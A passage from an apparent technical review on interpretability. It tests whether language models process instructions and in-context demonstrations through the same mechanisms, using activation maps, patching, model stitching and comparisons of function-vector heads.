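Multiplying ΔV by z₀ gives V(z − z₀), so (V + ΔV)z₀ = Vz. The MLP with changed weights and no text therefore receives the same signal as the original MLP with the text. ΔV is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. If the block has a residual connection, the equivalent change also includes a vector. In a ten-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

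However, ΔV depends on the query. Let V be the identity matrix, and suppose the text adds (0,2) to the attention output for every query. For a query with z₀ = (1,0), ΔV has rows (0,0) and (2,0). For one with z₀ = (0,1), it has rows (0,0) and (0,2). Applying the first change to the second query would have no effect. So the weight changes differ between queries even though the text shifts every query's output by the same vector.

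The formula also works for any z and any nonzero z₀, even if they are unrelated, so it can't be evidence that the model treats queries alike. The same is true of the relation that Xiong and colleagues derived for attention heads. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends the idea to the whole model, rewriting it as a linear system that reproduces its output almost exactly, but each input needs its own system.

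Whether one weight change works for many queries has to be tested. *Learning without training* fitted one weight change to up to 100 queries in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. When the fit included more queries, the changed model's predictions on new queries came closer to those of the original model given the full text. This is encouraging for that small model, but it is the same kind of evidence as a good held-out fit between prompts and leaves the same questions open.

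### When a hard task would force the same solution

Yamins and Nayebi make the best theoretical case that linearly related activations do come from the same computation. Their contravariance theory starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Their theorem about adjacent layers, described earlier, requires a linear match at both layers. A second theorem requires a match at only one late layer and implies that the individual units match in all the earlier layers compared.

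The proof works backwards through the layers. Suppose two networks have matching activations at one layer, and each computes them from a set of nonlinear units in the layer before. If neither set contains redundant units, the two sets must be the same, unless the weights take special values that a random choice would almost never produce. The same argument then applies one layer further back. If this also held for one model under two prompts, agreement in the output would be evidence of a shared mechanism, and the example of recalling and copying would be impossible.

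Another reason to expect convergence within a single model, independent of the theorem, is that training has to make one set of weights handle many kinds of prompt, and one circuit for retrieving capitals takes up less of the model than several do. Yamins and Nayebi cite related evidence from recurrent networks, in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained networks more similar even as their weights became more different.

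The theorem compares two networks and assumes they receive the same inputs, which is the easiest of its assumptions to satisfy. The model with a fixed instruction can count as one network and the model with five fixed demonstrations as the other, with the country as the input to both. This doesn't work if each country gets its own random demonstrations.

The theorem's minimality assumption, that the network has no redundant units, is much harder to defend because a language model that can both recall "Tokyo" and copy it has two ways to produce the same answer. Restricting the comparison to the units that each prompt uses might help, but finding those units would already answer most of the question of whether the prompts share components.

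The task also has to require most of the units in a layer, which naming capitals probably doesn't. The theorem for adjacent layers guarantees a match only for the share of units that the task requires. If naming capitals required 20 of the 14,336 hidden units in one of Llama-3.1-8B's MLPs, the guarantee would cover 0.14% of them. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use a considerable share of their units, but their argument is about predicting text in general and doesn't apply to a narrow task that a researcher picks out afterwards.

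Real matches are approximate. The version of the theorem that allows for error multiplies the error by a constant at each step backwards. If the constant were 1.5, an error would grow about 3,300-fold over 20 layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the constants for standard architectures. They also leave open whether training favours the special weight values that the proof excludes.

Even if two prompts met every condition, the theorem would not show that the same components produce the effect. It matches each unit in one network with some unit in the other, which is the most it could establish for separate networks, since they have no units in common. When both prompts are given to one model, unit 7 under the instruction might match unit 12 under the demonstrations, and these are different components.

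In transformers, the theory predicts matching units inside the MLPs and matching attention heads, but only a linear relation in the residual stream. A comparison based on the theory would therefore record the MLPs' hidden units and the heads' outputs and check, without fitting a map, whether each one responds to the queries in the same way under both prompts. It would also use a much wider range of questions than capitals, because under the theory a match is stronger evidence when the task needs more of the model.

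## Running the model on mapped activations

A map can fit well even if the model's later layers don't use the information it preserves. Testing claim 3, that later layers treat a mapped activation like a real one, therefore requires an experiment on the running model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did such an experiment by patching mapped activations between instructions. The method can be used with any two prompts, but a patched run can reach the right answer for reasons that don't involve a shared mechanism.

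### The test and its score

Suppose condition A is the bare query and condition B adds five demonstrations. The researcher fits a map on the training countries, chooses a layer and takes each held-out country x through four steps:

1. Run the model under A and under B, and record both answers and the last-token activations a(x) and b(x).
2. Run it under A again, but replace a(x) at the chosen layer with W·a(x) + c.
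3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the real b(x) in place of the mapped activation.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the map closes:

recovery = (accuracy with map − accuracy under A) / (accuracy under B − accuracy under A).

A recovery of 0 means that the patch didn't help, and 1 means that the patched model is as accurate as under B. Step 4 provides the ceiling. It is usually below 1, because the patch changes only the last token's activation. The numbers in this example are invented:

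| Activation at the chosen layer | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, prompt A | 20% | 0 |
| Random change of equal length | 17% | −0.05 |
| Map fitted on currencies | 5% | −0.25 |
| Shift only | 59% | 0.65 |
| Affine map | 65% | 0.75 |
| Real activation from prompt B | 74% | 0.90 |
| Full run under prompt B | 80% | 1 |

The affine map closes three quarters of the gap, which is 83% of what the real activation achieves.

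The recovery formula becomes unreliable when the model does well under both prompts. If accuracy is 88% with an instruction and 90% with demonstrations, a change of one percentage point moves recovery by 0.5. Swapping queries is a better test in this case. The researcher maps a(Chile) and inserts the result into a run under B on Japan. If later layers treat the mapped activation like b(Chile), the model should answer "Santiago" about as often as it does when the researcher inserts b(Chile) itself. It also helps to report how often the patched run and the run under B give the same answer, since two runs can be equally accurate but fail on different countries.

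### What a recovered answer can mean

*The map may have added a task direction.* In the invented example, a shift alone recovers 0.65, so most of the gain comes from adding one vector to every activation. The run under A already represented the country, and the later layers could find its capital once the patch added the task. This is evidence that those layers can use the bare-query representation of the country, but under A the model didn't find the capital without the patch.

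A further check is to apply a map fitted on currencies to prompts about capitals. If the model then answers "yen", the map contains the task. When A is an instruction, prompt A already specifies the task, so the check has a different meaning. If the currency map works on capitals in that case, it can't have supplied the task or the answers, so its success is better evidence for claim 3.

The random control changes the activations by the same length as the map does, but in a random direction. This control is needed because, in a task with two labels, a disturbance can raise accuracy just by weakening the model's bias towards one of them.

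*The map may have carried the answer.* By the late layers b(x) contains "Tokyo", so a map that predicts b(x) well will write "Tokyo" into the run, and the later layers only have to pass it on. To detect this, the researcher can multiply the mapped activation by the unembedding matrix, or train a probe on it, and see whether it already identifies the capital. Recovery is more informative at layers before this happens. The test answers should also be absent from the training set. This is impossible when the task is labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", so a held-out task with other answers is needed.

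*The map may have made the model compute its output in a way it normally doesn't.* A patched activation can be unlike any that the model produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that replacing single coordinates is bound to create such an activation if researchers make enough patches. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (0.9, 0) and the second from (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the disc, 1.27 from the centre.

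One way to detect such activations is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations with D above 2 by default. It treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. A fixed threshold of 2 would be too strict for a whole residual-stream vector. For normally distributed data D is typically about the square root of the number of dimensions, or 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing the mapped activations with held-out real ones from condition B avoids the problem.

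The researcher should also fit the reverse map, from B to A, and patch it into runs under B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) tested maps between pairs of representations and found that they often worked in only one direction, because one representation had lost information that the other kept. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that testing one direction can make two models look similar when they are not. If A is the bare query, the researcher should score the reverse test by how often the patched run reproduces the answer under A, including wrong answers, rather than by accuracy, since a good reverse map should make the model less accurate.

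### Why the map needs a restriction

A successful patch is weaker evidence when the map has more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. The theorem concerns a closely related test, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether the network implements it. A map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to an intermediate variable of the algorithm. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, translates the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

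The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as text is
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

If each input has a different activation and each possible output has an activation that produces it, an unrestricted map can send each input's activation to one that produces the output the algorithm predicts. This is possible regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

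The experiments used indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives the other something, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These models can't do the task, so the alignment worked in practice even without the last assumption. The maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, which is a strong reason to hold out answers as well as queries.

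A linear map applies one matrix to every input, so it can't store a separate output for each one. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A test that measures the model rather than the map should behave this way. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

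Restricting the map to a linear one assumes that the model stores the relevant variables along linear directions. If it stores one nonlinearly, a linear map can miss a mechanism that both prompts share. A more flexible map risks showing a shared mechanism where none exists, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no general way to choose between these risks. The linear maps in that paper were orthogonal matrices, like the Q in Procrustes. Most prompt comparisons use affine maps, which can also stretch and shrink directions, so the paper's results on linear maps are less reassuring for these comparisons.

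### Stitching together networks that have little in common

Patching mapped activations closely resembles *model stitching*, a method for comparing two networks. Researchers join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small linear layer called the stitch. They train only the stitch. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver, they call the two networks compatible. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a similarity score related to CKA can bound the error after stitching, so networks with similar activations should stitch well.

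Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks that represent very different information can also stitch well. In their most controlled experiment, the sender had learned to classify plain coloured images and the receiver to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They assigned each colour to a digit class, then trained and tested the stitch on the coloured images, which contained no digits. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task.

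Smith and colleagues then tried image classifiers trained on ImageNet. One experiment stitched such a network into a classifier for birdsong recordings. Another replaced the sending network's activations with random vectors in clusters, one cluster per class.

| Position of the stitch | Photographs into birdsong network | Clustered noise into photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 15.4% | 4.8% |
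| Before block 3 | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| Before block 5 | 75.6% | 100% |
| Before the final classifier | 88.4% | 100% |
| Receiver on its own task | 78.0% | 76.1% |

They also stitched a digit classifier to itself so that an image of 0 came out as 1, an image of 1 as 2, and so on. This worked too, especially in later layers. They attribute this to the sender's activations forming well-separated clusters, which a linear map can move onto the clusters the receiver normally takes as input, whatever the clusters represent. When they spread the noise clusters out, accuracy dropped. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a good linear map may exist that training didn't find.

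A map fitted to b(x) is less prone to this problem than a stitch trained on labels, because the pairing of activations fixes which answer goes with which query, so the researcher can't relabel 0 as 1. The problem remains in tasks with few answers. If the reviews form two clusters under A and two under B, one linear map can match them even if the model used different cues under each prompt to separate the reviews. Naming capitals is a better test than classifying reviews, because the map has to get hundreds of different answers right.

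### Patches that work through a dormant direction

Patching can mislead even without a map between prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation only along a chosen direction. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

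The input reaches the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ also contains x, but its output weight is 0. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0 in a normal run. If we patch the activation for x = 5 into a run on x = 1, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, so it only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

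Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the hidden units of an MLP that would change which name the model preferred. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all the hidden units slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

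A direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. After removal of the part that does not affect the relevant later heads, the reduction was still 127.5%. All earlier contributions to a token position pass through its residual stream, while information can bypass an MLP.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the conclusion because the test of removing the ignored part would also class h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network, as an illusion. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that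 the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure, because the direction that reduced the preference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that three components with such an effect would together change the answer. This disagreement is a reason to report recovery both in accuracy and in the difference between the two answers' scores.

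The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about whether a patch that works through a dormant direction reveals real structure in the network or only seems to. Makelov and colleagues' concern is the relevant one for comparing prompts, because a shared mechanism is one the model uses in ordinary runs under both prompts. But the h₃ example shows that their test can't decide the matter alone.

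Replacing the whole residual-stream vector avoids mixing parts of different activations, but using a linear map to produce the replacement can still give a misleading result. Suppose the activations under prompts A and B are a(x) = (x, 0) and b(x) = (0, x), and the later layers read only the second coordinate, so the model never uses x under A. A 90-degree rotation maps a(x) exactly onto b(x), and the patched run gives the same output as B. R-squared and recovery are both 1, even though the map moved x to the second coordinate, a step the model doesn't perform under A.

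### A task subspace in a language model

Patching only a small subspace limits how much a patch can bring in. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did this in Llama-3-8B with 34 kinds of factual relation, such as country to capital. At layer 30 of 32, they patched activations from a prompt with 12 consistent demonstrations into a baseline run, and measured recovery with the same formula as above. The paper describes the baseline as a prompt with corrupted demonstrations in some places and as zero-shot in others.

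| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The full run with demonstrations scored 66.0%. No map was necessary, because the later layers used the patched coordinates in the same way in both runs. The researchers also tried to redirect the model from one relation to another. This worked in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one from an unrelated task, so the effect is specific to the learned directions.

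These controls don't rule out that the patch carried the answer rather than the task. Tang and colleagues built the subspace from the directions in which activations vary together with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers, and they patched it two layers before the end. Both runs contained the same query, so the run with demonstrations had probably already produced "Tokyo" by that layer. The redirection test has the same weakness, because it takes activations for the same entity under the other relation. Patching from a run on France into a run on Japan would distinguish the two explanations, since the model should output "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the task and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

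Another of their experiments suggests that the effect of demonstrations isn't confined to the subspace. They took the change in activations that demonstrations produce and added it to zero-shot runs. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 12, accuracy rose from 51% to about 66% with the part of the change inside the subspace, and from 39% to 58% with the part outside it.

### A number subspace shared by text and images

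In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts images, on addition and subtraction problems with results up to 99. They presented the problems either as text or as a picture of the text. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they found a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48 in which swapping coordinates between two problems swaps the model's answers.

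They then tested whether a subspace from text works for images, and the reverse. Their recovery score is 0 for a random subspace and 1 for the subspace they had trained on the condition itself. They mapped the change from one number to another instead of the activation, which removes any constant shift between conditions. On held-out problems with the same operation, the averages were:

| Map between text and images | Recovery |
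|---|---|
| None, same directions reused | 53.2% |
| Scaling only | 0.6% |
| Rotation | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

A random rotation failed with or without scaling. The restricted map does nearly as well as the unrestricted one, so the unrestricted map's extra freedom can explain little of the result.

Juan and colleagues fitted the maps in both directions. For addition, the best scale was 0.64 from text to images and 1.28 from images to text. The product of the two scales is 0.82, whereas it would be 1 if one map exactly undid the other. Least squares produces this shortfall when the two sets of changes don't line up perfectly. The mean cosine between predicted and real changes was 0.90, and its square, 0.81, is close to the product of the scales.

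To test whether the subspace held only the next digit, the researchers split it into nine directions linked to the model's scores for digits and 13 that have no direct effect on those scores. Removing the nine eliminated the effect of the swap. The other 13 barely influenced the digit the model was about to write but did influence the one after it. When the researchers combined the nine directions from a problem whose answer was 52 with the 13 from one whose answer was 57, the model still wrote 5 first. In 77.6% of such cases, it then wrote the final digit of the second answer.

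The subspace therefore holds the whole number, not just the next token, and a rotation and scaling of it work across text and images. This strongly supports claim 3. It supports claim 5, that the model carries out the same steps, much more weakly, because the model may have finished the calculation by layer 43. Within one type of input, a subspace from addition recovered 77.3% of the effect in subtraction and vice versa, with no map, although the two operations are different. The 13 directions also showed the same arrangement of numbers when the model only had to repeat a number from its prompt.

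## Comparing the attention heads used under each prompt

Patching a whole activation transfers the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so it can't identify which heads contributed. Testing claim 4, that the same components produce the effect, requires ranking heads by how much each contributes to the right answer, once under the instruction and once under the demonstrations, and comparing the two rankings. The usual ranking method comes from work on function vectors.

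### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method for prompts with demonstrations. For naming capitals it works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations, keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. The average retains little about any one country but should retain the task.
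2. Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the change in probability, p(Tokyo | head replaced) − p(Tokyo | shuffled prompt).
4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the top heads' average outputs for capitals. The sum is the function vector for capitals.

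If the shuffled prompt gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.30 and replacing one head's output raises it to 0.34, that head's effect is 0.04.

In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues used the top 10, which at the last token attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. Adding the function vector to queries without demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where they used 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations. Adding the average of the whole activation instead of selected heads raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%. The vectors worked when added at early and middle layers but lost most of their effect at late ones, which suggests that later layers have to use the vector to find the answer.

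Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed something similar without selecting heads. They put an irrelevant query after the demonstrations, took the last token's whole activation at a middle layer, and patched it into a query without demonstrations. This preserved about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while queries with neither demonstrations nor patching reached 10–20%. The patched vector could even override demonstrations of a different task. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense and the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Information about the task evidently passes through the last token's activation, but this experiment can't show which heads put it there.

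Step 3 tests whether a head can help, but not whether the model depends on it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested for dependence by disabling heads in 12 models. They found that few-shot performance depended mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, especially in larger models, and less on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

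### Two lists of twenty heads

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. In step 2, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text, where the original method used shuffled demonstrations. They ranked heads using 50 datasets. Vectors from instructions also raised accuracy on bare queries, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 top-ranked heads for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and, as mentioned earlier, 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The counts were the same in the versions Meta had trained to follow instructions.

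To judge these numbers, we need to know how many heads two unrelated lists would share. If someone drew two lists of 20 at random from N heads, the expected overlap would be

20 × 20 / N.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so the overlap expected by chance is 0.39 heads, and the probability of sharing four or more is about 0.0004. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so the expected overlap is 0.60, and sharing seven would be far less likely still.

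This calculation treats all layers alike, although heads with large effects tend to cluster in the middle layers. If both lists came from the same ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 320 heads, the expected overlap by chance would be 1.25 heads, and the probability of four or more would be about 3%. The overlap is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but part of it may only reflect this clustering.

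An overlap of 20 is also an unrealistic maximum, because rankings vary even when the kind of prompt stays the same. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* ranked heads for one stage of its pattern task after 1, 2, 4 and 10 demonstrations. In Gemma 2 2B, four heads were in the top five every time, but in Qwen 3 4B only one was. A researcher can estimate a fair maximum by splitting the demonstration prompts in half and ranking the heads separately on each half. If the two halves share 12 of their top 20 heads, an overlap of 4 between conditions should be compared with 12 rather than 20.

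Rankings can also vary because a model has several ways to do a task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task, with a penalty that pushed the gates towards 0, and counted a head as helpful if its gate stayed open. On questions about syntax, 68.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads were helpful in at least one of ten runs with different random seeds, but only 1.4% were helpful in all ten. The researchers conclude that the model contains several small sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. The results were more stable for mathematics, where 25.3% of heads were helpful in every run.

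Two prompts could therefore produce different lists of heads because the method happened to find different sufficient sets. Disabling heads is a better test than comparing lists. Using a variant of the gating method, Nam and colleagues suppressed either instruction following or learning from demonstrations without disrupting the other, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different heads.

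### Adding vectors and swapping heads

Davidson and colleagues also tested whether the two function vectors carry different information. Adding both to the model's activations generally gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Doubling matched the combination less often when the researchers tested each vector in the other's setting, such as an instruction vector on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. The vectors may therefore also differ in content, but the experiment doesn't establish how much that contributes to the gain.

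In another test, they selected heads under one condition and built the vector from those heads' outputs under the other. Accuracy always fell compared with an ordinary function vector. It usually fell less for instruction heads with demonstration outputs than for the reverse combination. The heads' average causal effects, in percentage points of probability, showed a similar asymmetry:

| Heads selected using | Effect measured using | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
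|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions use heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the heads used for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. For the 8B model, the values compared are 0.31 and 0.10.

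The comparison reverses if each effect is divided by the best effect in its setting. The instruction heads achieve 23% of the demonstration heads' effect with demonstrations, while the demonstration heads achieve 33% of the instruction heads' effect with instructions. For the 3B model, the shares are 21% and 50%. The absolute effects are larger with demonstrations because a few heads have very large effects in that setting. The accuracy results still favour the researchers' interpretation, but the causal effects alone don't show which set of heads transfers better.

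The four heads that appear in both lists for the 8B model complicate this further. If their effects were typical of demonstration heads, they alone would give the instruction list 20% of the demonstration list's score. That is nearly all of the 23%, leaving little for the other sixteen heads to contribute.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs decode into words for the task. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and examined the ten highest-scoring tokens. For the capitals task, a head counted as a "lexical task head" on a prompt if at least one of these tokens was on a prepared list of words such as "city" and "capital". It counted for a prompting style if it did so on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The 73% overlap mentioned earlier is the average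 for these heads over 17 tasks.

The 10% threshold is lenient, since a head that names the task on 12% of instruction prompts and 95% of few-shot prompts counts as shared. The result therefore depends on a further experiment, in which the researchers tested whether the heads' outputs have the same effect under both prompt styles. They averaged the outputs over prompts of one style, scaled the average, and patched it into bare queries that the model had answered incorrectly. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from the same heads during a related task, such as naming a currency, did not have this effect on queries about capitals.

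This is good evidence that these heads supply an interchangeable signal about the task. The signal isn't always enough, since it recovered from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they studied are only part of how the model represents a task, and that function vectors differ between instructions and demonstrations.

They also found that lexical task heads had larger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. As the researchers added demonstrations, the number of active heads or the size of their outputs rose with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. Scaling up the outputs corrected some of the wrong answers. Two prompts may therefore use the same heads to different degrees, and comparing only the top 20 heads for each can make it look as if they use different ones.

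### How both results can be true

Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a difference in models doesn't explain the gap between 4 shared heads out of 20 and 73%. In that model, Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads.

The choice of baseline could produce much of this separation. Shuffled demonstrations such as "England: Santiago" still show that the answer should be a city. If a head that writes "cities" also does so under the shuffled prompt, replacing its output with the average changes little, and its causal effect is close to zero. Irrelevant text before the query gives no such clue, so the same head could have a large effect when that text is the baseline for an instruction. A head that does the same thing under both prompts could then appear on only one of the lists. Patching both sets of outputs into the same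 bare query, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a head that helps with only one task. Suppose a head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.10 when the task is to name a capital, and has no effect on the other 49 tasks. Its average effect is 0.002, below the mean of 0.0028 for the top 20 instruction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues' method could miss this head, but Yang and colleagues' method could find it because it considers each task separately.

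Testing heads one at a time can miss those that only work together. If the model outputs "Tokyo" only when two heads both supply the task, replacing either head's output alone has no effect, and both score zero. Selecting heads by the words their outputs decode to can miss others, since a head may represent the task in a form that doesn't decode into recognisable words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even where such decoding fails.

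Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared two rules for selecting attention heads. They used prompts with demonstrations, covering seven relations, such as a word and its opposite, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, the same type of question in another language, and multiple choice. One rule ranked heads by causal effect, much as Todd and colleagues had done. The other ranked them by the extent to which their outputs were more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, regardless of format. In four models, the two top-20 lists shared between 0 and 4 heads. In Llama-3.1-8B they shared one, close to the 0.39 expected by chance.

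The two kinds of head also had different effects on the model. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top heads under each rule and used the sums to steer Llama-3.1-70B towards the opposite of "salty". The sum from the causal heads is a function vector, and its effect depended on the format it came from:

| Source of the vector | Causal heads | Heads with consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
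| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| French, open-ended | "su", as in *sucré* (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The table shows the token whose probability rose most. The function vector contained the format as well as the relation. Some of the difference Davidson and colleagues found between instructions and demonstrations could likewise come from prompt format rather than how the model represents the task. The heads with consistent outputs generalised better across formats, but they usually had a weaker effect, and their outputs did almost nothing when added to bare queries. A researcher who looks only for consistency between prompts may therefore select heads that do little to produce the answer.

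### A circuit that works without examples

Earlier research had identified a three-stage circuit for the ABA and ABB patterns. "Abstraction" heads represent the words in each example as variables. "Induction" heads at the end of the query predict which variable comes next, and "retrieval" heads turn that variable back into a word. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* examines whether this circuit already functions when the prompt contains no examples.

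The 16 heads in the patching experiment described earlier, on Gemma 2 2B, were 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads. The researcher left out the abstraction heads because they act on the last word of each example, and a bare query has no examples. Patching the two groups separately gave the following accuracies:

| Outputs patched into the bare query | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 7.5% |
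| 16 random heads from outside the circuit | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 9 retrieval heads | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 induction heads | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| All 16 circuit heads | 56.0% | 72.5% |

The model answered the same query differently depending on whether the patched outputs came from ABA or ABB examples, so those outputs determined which rule it applied. Results were similar in other models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where patching the circuit raised accuracy on ABA from 2.5% to 72%.

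The gain from patching all 16 heads doesn't by itself show that the circuit works without examples. The runs with examples ended in the same query, so the retrieval heads' outputs may already have contained the answer. Patching only the induction heads is more informative, because the run without examples then has to turn the predicted variable into a word. Patching them raised accuracy on ABA in Gemma to 23%, even when their outputs came from prompts with entirely different words. Those outputs can't have contained the answer, so the later heads must have retrieved it from the query.

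Adding a function vector to bare queries in Gemma gave clearer evidence. It raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, but to only 13% when the researcher disabled the nine retrieval heads. Most of the vector's effect therefore depended on those heads, which could work without demonstrations. Disabling the induction heads instead left accuracy at 65%, which suggests that the vector largely replaced their output. However, the vector had to be 25 times its normal size, since at normal size accuracy was only 2%. A random vector of the same enlarged length gave 0%, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. The experiment shows that the retrieval heads can work this way when given an unusually strong signal, but it doesn't establish that they do so in ordinary runs.

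These results support the view that the later part of the circuit is ready to apply a rule before the model sees any examples. It is inactive on a bare query because nothing in the prompt specifies which rule to apply. Gemma's behavior fits this account. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 10, largely the same heads had the strongest causal effects in each stage, while individual heads' effects grew up to eightfold. Whether the abstraction stage would also work without examples remains untested.

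### From shared heads to shared steps

Even a complete overlap between two lists of heads would not settle claim 5, that the model carries out the same steps. Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs between formats and found the same causal heads as before. Yet the function vectors for one relation were almost perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the same heads produced very different vectors in the two formats. Davidson and colleagues compared the outputs of shared heads under instructions and demonstrations and found them more similar in later layers than in earlier ones.

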